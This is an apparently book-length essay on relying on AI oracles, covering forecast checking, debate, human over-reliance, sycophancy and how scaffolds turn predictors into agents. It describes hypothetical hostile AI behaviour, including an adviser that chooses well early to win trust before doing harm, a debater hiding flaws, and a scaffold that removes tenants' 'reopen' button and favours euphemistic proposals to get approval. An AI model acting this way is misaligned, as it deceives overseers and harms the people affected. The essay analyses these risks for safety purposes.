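Engineers might prove that a bulldozer's frame can carry a certain load if the steel has a certain strength, but they still have to test the steel. An experiment gives weaker assurance than a proof because it covers only the cases that somebody tries. If the brakes fail on one steep descent in 500, a prototype has an 82% chance of completing 100 descents without a failure. The engineers would need about 1,500 descents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the brakes fail only in extreme cold, no number of summer tests will reveal the fault.

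Tests of a design are more informative when the test plan didn't come from the oracle that produced the design. If an oracle failed to account for cold weather when it designed brakes, it may also leave cold weather out of the tests it suggests.

Nobody can check a forecast of next year's tax revenue in advance, but the minister can check how the oracle's earlier forecasts turned out. This requires many forecasts. Suppose events the oracle gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, there is a 21% chance that at least 18 of the events have happened, which would make the oracle look well calibrated or even too cautious. After 200 forecasts, the chance that at least 180 have happened is below one in 1,000.

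The score also depends on how hard the questions are. If every event on a list has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 1% each time, her expected squared error is only 0.0099, but anyone who knew the usual rate could do as well. In a fair comparison, the oracle and a group of human forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes. Questions about past events are less suitable, because the oracle may have read the answers in training.

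An oracle's good record is the best evidence that it will answer new questions of the same kind accurately. But hundreds of accurate forecasts of next month's inflation are little evidence that it can predict how a new economic order would work in thirty years. A record is also a poor test of forecasts of rare disasters. If an oracle gives a disaster a one-in-10,000 chance each year and the true chance is one in 1,000, fifty years without the disaster are likely either way.

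### Debate before a judge

When nobody can prove, test or score an answer in time, two models can debate it. In the usual form of debate, they defend different answers to the same question, taking turns to make arguments and criticise each other's. A judge who knows less than either model picks the winner. If developers also use debate for training, they reward the winner. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise mistakes they couldn't find alone, because the opponent can point them out.

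Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to examine. Suppose one model defends a tax plan with a 1,000-step argument. Its opponent divides the argument into ten parts and picks the one it considers wrong, then repeats this twice, each time dividing the part it just picked. After three rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge decides the debate by checking it.

This works only if the opponent can find the mistake. The opponent may have good reason to believe that the conclusion is false without knowing which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. If it picks one at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the faulty step. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and rules for the false conclusion. A dishonest debater could deliberately write arguments in which mistakes are hard to find.

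The participants can also cause failures. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot, so neither would raise the objection that matters. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 shared one when they misjudged their Hanabi teammates. The judge might prefer the more confident speaker, and a reward for winning would then teach the models to sound confident, much as approval training teaches flattery. If the models defend two different economic orders, the judge may correctly pick the better argued plan even though both are terrible.

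Debate is weaker than the other checks because it ends with the judge's opinion. It is most useful when the dispute leads to something she can verify herself, such as a quotation, a sum or a small experiment.

### Acting on an answer that nobody can check in time

The duty engineer at the river authority has to decide whether to open the sluices before Thursday, so she can't wait to see whether the oracle's 70% chance of an overflow was a good forecast. But she can work out how wrong it would have to be to change her decision. Suppose that opening the sluices would flood some pasture, costing £20,000, but would certainly prevent the levee from overflowing, which would cost £1 million. She should open them if the chance of an overflow is more than 2%. The oracle's estimate could be more than 60 percentage points too high and opening them would still be the right decision. She therefore needs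 only enough independent evidence, such as the river level and the weather forecast, to be confident that the chance is above 2%.

This method depends on knowing roughly how much harm a mistake would do. It works less well for the economic order, where the harm from failure is as uncertain as the answer. The remaining precautions in that case are to start with a small trial, decide in advance which results would end it, and keep the old arrangements running until the trial is over. Some effects take longer to appear than any trial lasts, and a few answers can do harm as soon as people learn them. If nobody can check an answer or undo its effects, the oracle's good reputation on other questions is a weak reason to act on it.

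The engineer's calculation also assumes that the oracle's errors are unintentional. An adviser with harmful aims would give wrong answers where they would do the most damage.

### How much to tell an adviser whose aims are unknown

People usually give an adviser as much relevant information as they can. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask whether this is wise when the adviser is an AI that may share its user's aims or may want the opposite. In their mathematical model, a designer decides what information the AI receives about each patient and how many patients will get a treatment. The AI then chooses which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 point if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

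Take 180 patients, of whom 80 would benefit. If the AI has complete information and must choose 80 people, a well-meaning AI picks exactly the right ones and earns 80 points. A hostile AI uses the same information to pick 80 of the 100 who wouldn't benefit, and loses 80 points. A cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case a weight of 3/8 would value this arrangement at

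5/8 × (−80) + 3/8 × 80 = −20 points.

She would do better to ignore the AI and treat nobody.

But she could also limit what the AI knows. Suppose that she removes details that would identify the patients least likely to benefit, so that in any group the AI can single out, at least a third would benefit. She also reduces the number of treatments to 30. A well-meaning AI can still find 30 people who will all benefit. The worst that a hostile AI can do is choose 30 people of whom only 10 benefit, which loses 10 points. The designer now values the arrangement at

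5/8 × (−10) + 3/8 × 30 = 5 points.

Most of these patients wouldn't benefit from the treatment, so it is worth giving only to those who stand out as likely to. The designer therefore deliberately gives the AI information that can identify clear successes, but only limited information that could identify clear failures. If most patients would benefit, the designer would treat everyone by default and instead limit the information that could identify clear successes.

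Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the AI has unrestricted information, every point the designer adds to the best case lowers the worst case by a point, even if she limits the number of treatments. Only limiting the AI's information can improve this trade-off.

They also compare age groups, using an example in which the treatment would help 4 in 9 patients aged 18–39, 7 in 10 of those aged 40–75, and 1 in 10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, she should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest patients, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest. The chance of success is closest to one half in the youngest group, so that is where she is least sure what to do without advice and can do the most to limit a hostile AI.

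An oracle would normally report each patient's chance of benefiting and leave the choice to a doctor. Fudenberg and Liang show that this can't make the designer better off and may make them worse off. If the doctor treats everyone with a reported chance of at least 50%, a hostile AI can influence both how many people she treats and which ones. Restricting the system to answers therefore doesn't protect patients in this case unless the hospital also limits the number of treatments.

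In practice, the hardest part would be knowing how much a piece of information reveals. A hospital could remove a genetic test from the records, but a capable AI might infer the result from a doctor's notes. In the model, the designer can set any limits on information she likes, which leaves unanswered which limits would be possible with real data. The AI in the model is also either completely aligned or completely hostile, whereas a real system might mostly share the hospital's aims.

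The model covers a single round of decisions. Over several rounds, the hospital could compare the AI's choices with what happened to the patients and learn whether to trust it. Fudenberg and Liang leave this case for future work, and note that the early rounds would provide evidence about the AI's aims but could harm the first patients. A hostile AI that expected this test could choose well in the early rounds and wait to do harm until the hospital gave it more information and patients.

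## How people act on the advice

A doctor who reads an oracle's estimates for her patients still has to decide whom to treat. She is part of the system, like anyone who consults an oracle. What she types limits what the oracle can tell her. She then judges how far to believe the answer and acts on that judgment. Any of these steps can go wrong, even if the oracle is accurate and has no goal of its own.

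### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A reader who accepts every answer also scores 90. A more sceptical reader who corrects 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrules 9 of the correct answers scores 90 − 9 + 5 = 86, which is worse than accepting everything, even though she caught half the errors.

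Disagreeing with the adviser raises her score only if

(1 − a)c > af,

where a is the share of answers the adviser gets right, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that she overrules. With a at 0.9 and c at 0.5, she breaks even if she overrules 5 of the 90 right answers, or 5.6%. If the adviser improves to 99%, she breaks even at about 0.5%. A better adviser therefore makes it harder for a reader to add anything by disagreeing.

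This sum counts all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as overruling a right one, the trusting reader's mistakes add up to 100 units and the sceptic's to 5 × 10 + 9 = 59. A pharmacist looking for lethal drug combinations may be right to overrule answers more often than her score alone would justify.

### Members of the public with a medical adviser

Accurate models can be of little help to their users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to imagine happening at home. Each participant chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed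 the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The group not assigned a model chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

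The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when it had the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed by the user at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from incomplete questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

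The second drop came after the model answered and was partly due to under-reliance, since users left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. Accepting every suggestion wouldn't have worked well either, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their own judgement hardly improved the proportion.

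These failures would have been hard to predict from the usual tests. A model could score above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients also got better results than real people did. All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the first drop. A user would still have to pick the right suggestion from several plausible ones.

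### Doctors with good advice and bad advice

Doctors know far more about medicine than the participants in that trial, but early results with them were also disappointing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

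Later trials found larger gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians decided how to manage a patient's care rather than making a diagnosis, and those with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. They scored 6.5 percentage points higher than physicians without it, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

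Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how the advice reached the doctor. Their version of GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Among 70 American clinicians, the average score was 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI answered first. The paper gives the model's score alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results section, so doctors using the AI still didn't measurably outperform it.

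These tests favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the facts. In practice, collecting those facts is much of a doctor's work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 physicians question simulated patients by voice, with and without an AI that listened and offered suggestions. Over 260 consultations, the physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. They never had reference books, which makes the AI look more useful than it would in a normal surgery. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

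Combining human judgment with AI advice has worked best so far on narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

All these averages depend on how often the advice is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured the effect of wrong advice by putting deliberate errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half received ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. The physicians didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

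The physicians who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those who did not, after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which bad advice reduced their accuracy significantly below what they had achieved unaided.

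A misleading case can lead a physician and an AI to the same wrong diagnosis independently, and without a comparison group, researchers would count that as over-reliance. Cusacovich and colleagues provided one by also generating the AI's suggestions in consultations where the physician couldn't see them. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who didn't see it. The advice therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and with so few consultations, even that could be chance.

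### Systems that people tell to persuade

An oracle with no goals of its own can still be used to persuade people of someone else's position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by supplying information.

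Members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid research, while the AI models raised it by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Those debaters then raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was not clearly better than before.

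The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

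The total number of claims a persuader made predicted their persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). So an operator's feeling that an answer is honest is very weak evidence that it is.

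In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore had little lasting effect, but the experiments don't show what happens to someone who consults the same adviser every day.

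### Advisers that agree too readily

A model that has learned to win approval may argue for whatever its user already believes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read an AI's reply to a made-up dispute, and another 800 talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Replies that endorsed what people had done made them less inclined to repair the relationship than replies that did not.

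*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which agreeable models made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and more likely to think themselves intelligent and empathetic. The same people rated the agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Users are also unlikely to notice sycophancy, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026).

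Sycophancy also interferes with correction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes one set of medical and mathematical questions on which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. If a nurse wrongly questions a correct dose and the model then agrees with her, her own mistake will look like a second opinion. The record of the conversation would show the two in agreement, and it would be hard to tell afterwards that she had overruled the model's original answer.

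A user could ask a colleague instead, but long use of a flattering AI adviser may make that less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that supported users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. It reports that, over time, the supportive AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying.

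### Moving a decision without an aim

An adviser's wording can influence decisions without flattery or argument. A hospital's oracle might tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements are true, and the oracle has to choose some wording. Suppose 60 in 100 patients choose the operation after reading the first statement, and 50 after reading the second. An oracle that habitually used the first would lead 10 more patients in every 100 to have the operation, although nothing in the model favours surgery.

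Selection has a similar effect. If twelve facts bear on the operation and the patient will read only three, the choice of those three may determine the patient's decision, even if all twelve are accurate. The persuasion experiments suggest that the number of reasons matters too. An answer might give eight reasons for the operation and two against it only because the training data contained more articles by surgeons, and that imbalance could push the patient towards surgery.

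The evidence that a confident tone persuades people is weaker. One participant in the British medical trial explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage. A calm answer with many facts may be more persuasive than an emphatic one.

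These influences matter more when one model advises many people. The habits of thousands of different advisers would partly cancel out, but if a million patients consult one model, and its habit leads an extra one in ten to choose an operation, that adds 100,000 operations. No patient could detect this, because each sees only one answer, and that answer is accurate.

Errors from a shared model are also distributed differently from independent errors. Suppose 1,000 doctors answer questions independently and each is wrong 10% of the time. On a typical question, about 100 of them mislead their patients, and the other 900 may notice and object. If all 1,000 instead pass on the answers of one model that is also wrong on 10% of questions, they all give the same wrong answer on those questions. The average error rate is the same, but a patient who seeks a second opinion on one of those questions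 gets the same wrong answer again. Some harms also grow with the number of people who make the same choice. If every pharmacy switches to the same substitute drug in the same week, the drug may run out.

If the model's mistakes were mostly random, they would be easier to discover, because people who compared notes would find that they had received different advice.

### What operators can do

#### Deciding first

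The usual advice is to decide before looking at the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to answer before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower.

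Deciding before reading the AI's advice may still be a useful precaution. The AI was right most of the time, so anything that kept clinicians from following it was likely to lower their scores. Deciding first should help most when the advice is wrong, and the researchers had not planted any errors. It also showed clinicians what the AI added. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read its reply and fell in 12.

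In the trial, clinicians who reached their own decision before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An operator who wants an independent opinion should therefore write down her answer where the AI can't read it.

#### Stated uncertainty and second opinions

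Warnings work better when they identify which answer to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

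The rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families, so the trial tested second opinions as well as stated uncertainty. Its results don't show how much each contributed, or how much the general accuracy figure did. Half the recommendations each physician received were wrong, far more than a good adviser would normally get wrong. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, a traffic light that turned red for 5% of the correct ones would produce about five false alarms for each error it caught, and physicians might learn to ignore it.

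A general warning seems to do much less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI. Telling them the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Telling them it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and consider it less objective, but it didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People who have read the label may wrongly believe they have allowed for the flattery.

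According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, giving reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when an error is most likely to go unnoticed.

#### Training

The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They still lost 14 points when the advice contained errors. The training may have prevented a larger loss, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The traffic light also raised the scores of physicians who had already had AI training, which suggests that trained physicians can still benefit from help with individual answers.

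#### Time and length

Using an adviser properly takes time. Physicians in the trial of management decisions spent about two minutes longer on each case when they had GPT-4, and the simulated consultations with a listening AI took 10.7% longer. None of these trials varied the time allowed, so they don't show how a deadline affects reliance. An operator in a hurry has less time to check an answer, but requiring her to spend ten minutes on each one might make her wait without checking more carefully.

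Limiting a model's answers can make them less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to short messages at human speed, the models' influence on people's attitudes fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell, by about 12 points out of 100. An operator who worries about being persuaded too easily can ask for the two or three most important considerations on each side, then request more detail about the ones she doubts.

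### When a better adviser makes a worse reader

All these measures require effort from the reader, who has less reason to make it as the adviser improves. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a theoretical model of this problem by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues at the University of Toronto. In the model, improving an AI can leave a firm worse off if employees respond by paying less attention.

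A more accurate adviser can leave a firm with more mistakes if people stop checking its advice. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clerk who checks them all corrects 16 of the 20 errors, so 96 cases end up right. The firm then buys a better adviser that is right in 94 cases. Checking would now correct about 5 errors instead of 16, so the clerk may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. If she stops, she saves a great deal of work, but the firm makes 6 mistakes instead of the 4 it made with the worse adviser.

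In Athey's model, a firm might leave decisions to employees even when the AI would decide better, because people who are in charge have more reason to gather information. It might also prefer an AI that errs often enough to keep employees alert, or one whose recommendations they dislike, since they would then have to study the case to argue against it. For example, a manager who wants to hire people like himself would read every application if the AI kept recommending somebody else. But he might then use what he learned to hire the person he already wanted.

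The model shows that such cases are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. The closest measurement, from a study Sánchez describes, is of skill rather than effort. The study looked at doctors who had routinely used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed in between. But if the AI did cause the decline, telling these doctors to check its work more carefully would not be enough, because they would first need to regain the skill to do so.

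## How an answering system becomes one that acts

Once a clerk stops checking a model's answers before passing them on, her employer may see little reason to keep paying her. A programmer could replace her with a scaffold, a program that puts questions to the model and acts on its answers. This can turn a predictor into an agent without changing the predictor itself.

### The loop

Suppose a letting agency has 400 open repair requests. Its manager connects a predictor to the agency's mailbox and booking system, and types in a goal: "Fewer than 100 open repair requests by 31 March." The scaffold then works through five steps:

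1. It gets a list of ten possible actions, either from a second model or from a fixed menu.
2. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the agency is to reach the goal if the software takes that action now.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to a record, which it includes with every later question.
5. It goes back to the first step, unless the agency has reached the goal or the deadline has passed.

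In the first round, the predictor might give a 45% chance of success to booking extra plumbers and 30% to asking tenants which problems are urgent. It gives 95% to emailing all the tenants and closing every request that gets no reply within a day. All three estimates could be accurate. The scaffold sends the emails and closes 320 requests the next day, but most of the broken boilers have not been repaired.

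Over five rounds, this loop needs only 50 answers from the predictor. But an action's chance of success depends on what the scaffold does next, so each answer has to account for the later steps. A more thorough scaffold would compare complete plans before acting. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans. At a tenth of a second per plan, the predictor could assess them all in under three hours. A person reading one plan a minute for eight hours a day would need about 208 working days.

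The goal is in the sentence the manager typed, which the scaffold repeats in every question. If she changed it to "At least 300 completed repairs by 31 March", the same predictor would serve that goal just as well. She chose the goal, but whoever wrote the scaffold also made choices that affect the result, such as always taking the action with the highest probability, no matter how much it harms the tenants.

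The repetition also makes the whole system more consistent than the model inside it. The scaffold gives the model the same goal each time, along with a record of what has worked so far, so the system can follow a long-term plan.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that somebody could convert their Scientist AI into a system that acts. That person would only need to ask it what to do to achieve a goal and keep giving it the observations that follow each action. The researchers worried mainly about people doing this deliberately, for military or economic purposes, and leaving out the safeguards.

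The suggestion could also come from the system's own answer. *Tools want to become agents* imagines somebody asking a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the title, this doesn't require the tool to want anything. Veedrac's text predictor recommended its own scaffold for much the same reason. The letting agent could refuse the suggestion, or ask for plans that her staff could carry out themselves.

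### Whether use creates agency

When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their 2025 paper on a forum, readers disagreed about whether an oracle would remain distinct from an agent once people used it. One commenter wrote that if people act on the system's advice in any way, it is an agent. Another replied that agency surely depends on how developers train a model rather than how people use it. A third suggestion was that the model alone isn't an agent, but the model together with a way of using it might be.

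The most careful reply separated two claims. One is that somebody can turn an oracle into an agent, which hardly anyone in the discussion denied. The other is that people must either ignore an oracle or accept that it is as much of an agent as any other system. The reply rejected this second claim because of how the two kinds of system select their outputs. A powerful agent selects outputs that will cause a certain result even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to change with the resistance it expects. An oracle selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone will do with them. If people respond differently, they get a different result. (The reply set aside forecasts that fulfil themselves.)

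The main objection was that people respond to answers in very predictable ways. Someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot will usually use the code it gives. Another critic gave the example of a model that only rates the quality of chess moves. It becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated moves, although the model itself hasn't changed.

The chess example shows that a small change in use can create an agent, but not that all predictors are equally dangerous. One commenter ranked training methods by how directly they reward results in the world. The highest-ranked method, which almost guarantees a powerful agent, trains a system that takes many actions over several years and learns from a company's share price. Today's language models, which learn from rewards on much shorter tasks, rank several steps lower. The lowest-ranked method scores a system only on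 its outputs and could produce a powerful agent only by accident or by copying. Someone replied that if output-based training needs much more computing to reach a given level of ability, the extra computing might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate this without experiments.

### With and without a person's approval

We can test both views on the letting agency example. Suppose first that the manager has to approve every action. She sees that the proposal to close requests after a day's silence would leave tenants without heating, and refuses it. The scaffold then offers the next-best option, booking more plumbers. The predictor doesn't change its answers to get round her, so her refusal changes what happens to the tenants. In this case, it is misleading to call the system as much of an agent as any other.

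Now suppose that approval is automatic. The scaffold closes the 320 requests, and angry tenants start reopening them. The next round of questions mentions this, and the predictor correctly reports that removing the "reopen" button would give the agency its best chance of reaching the goal. The scaffold removes the button. The predictor is still as honest as it was in the first case, but the system as a whole now keeps pursuing its goal against people's resistance, which is the worrying behavior of agents described in the careful reply.

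So the commenter who located agency in the model together with its use seems to be right, and one of the two cases is much more dangerous than the other. Honest answers still help in the second case. If the manager asks the predictor directly what will happen to the tenants, she will get an honest answer, and if she deletes the loop, the predictor has no reason to stop her. But she has to ask the question or notice the problem in time.

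Her approval also protects the tenants only if the scaffold asks the right question. It could ask for the chance of success if the agency *carries out* an action, or if the software *proposes* it. The second question makes her own reaction part of the plan. Suppose a proposal achieves nothing when she turns it down:

| Proposal | Success if carried out | Chance that she approves | Success if proposed |
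|---|---|---|---|
| Book more plumbers | 45% | 90% | 41% |
| Close requests after one day without a reply | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| "Archive inactive requests" (the same action) | 95% | 70% | 67% |

A scaffold that uses the second question will pick the euphemism, even though the predictor did not distort any figure. The bakery owner's program misled her because its developers had built it to optimise her profits. Here, two harmless-looking parts produce the same result through a badly worded question. Programmers can avoid this by asking only about actions as carried out, and by fixing in advance how the software describes each kind of action.

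The difference between the two cases can also disappear without any change to the software. If the manager starts approving everything unread, as people tend to do with a usually reliable adviser, the agency in effect has automatic approval, even though a person is still recorded as the approver.

### An agent built on an honest predictor

LawZero's researchers now want to build agents as well as oracles. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he had overemphasized systems without agency, because the world is demanding agents. He plans to build an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

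This would help the letting agency. If the safety goal is that every tenant has working heating, closing the requests might have only a 5% chance of achieving both goals, while booking plumbers has a 40% chance, so the scaffold would book the plumbers. The manager can state the safety goal in ordinary language without having to define harm mathematically. Bengio expects the predictor to give less certain answers when a statement has several interpretations, and the scaffold could then reject the action. But the safety goal would still leave out any harm that nobody thought to mention.

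Wiblin raised an old criticism of the Scientist AI, that someone could too easily turn it into an agent by picking whichever action it predicts is most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed that the agent would work this way, but said the real danger was over-optimisation. A guardrail is never perfect, so if developers train a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) separately from it, a clever policy may find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong.

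A large search can do the same. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 plans are harmful and the guardrail blocks 99% of those, so ten get through. If the scaffold picked a permitted plan at random, it would have about a one in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful one. But the scaffold picks the plan with the highest score, so it will pick a harmful plan if any of the ten scores highest, and harmful plans often score well because they take shortcuts.

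Bengio proposes two remedies. First, the system would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it could reject plans it can't judge well. Second, developers would train the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network answering different kinds of question, and would avoid optimising the policy where the guardrail is uncertain. The second remedy seems more important, because even a good filter may miss one harmful plan in ten, and a single such plan can cause harm. Joint training wouldn't remove the problem if somebody then added a separate search, so the number of plans that a scaffold may compare is also a safety setting.

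Bengio claims that such an agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and challenging, meaning one that a network with random settings could reach only by incredible luck. He described this as recent work that he had not yet talked about much. The theorem that his team published in July covers only the predictor, and there are several reasons why its protection doesn't simply carry over to an agent:

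- Consequence-invariant training never selects a predictor for what its answers cause, but a scaffold selects actions for exactly that reason. Safety then depends on the scaffold's criteria.
- In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the team count it as an extra protection that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, since some harmful strategies need one. The scaffold's record provides a memory.
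- The record contains text from outside, such as tenants' emails, and the theorem doesn't cover hostile text.
- If the manager asks for fewer open requests and gets them at her tenants' expense, the harm comes from her goal and not from the predictor.

Bengio said that a capable agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero cannot afford. Early versions of the system will probably not meet all the conditions that the mathematics requires, though he expects them to improve on existing monitors. An agent of this kind is therefore a plausible research goal with a partial theory behind it, but it is too early to treat it as a safe product.

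### Why deployers add tools

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that deployers will connect oracles to systems that let them act, even if leaving them unconnected would be safer. People who ask for directions to the airport mostly want to be at the airport, so they would rather pay for a system that gets them there than for one that only advises them.

Speed adds to the pressure to take people out of the loop. Suppose each round of the letting agency's loop takes the software 10 seconds and the manager 50 seconds. Even infinitely fast software would make the round only 1.2 times as fast, while removing the manager makes it six times as fast. If better software then needs only one second, removing her makes the round 51 times as fast. Keeping a person in the loop therefore slows it by a larger factor as the AI improves. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading,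 which moves too fast for many human checks and where people may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

He also describes what happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the program's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. It was easy to see when people had stopped helping because chess has clear rules and a final score, but a letting agency that removed its manager might take months to learn what problems she had been preventing.

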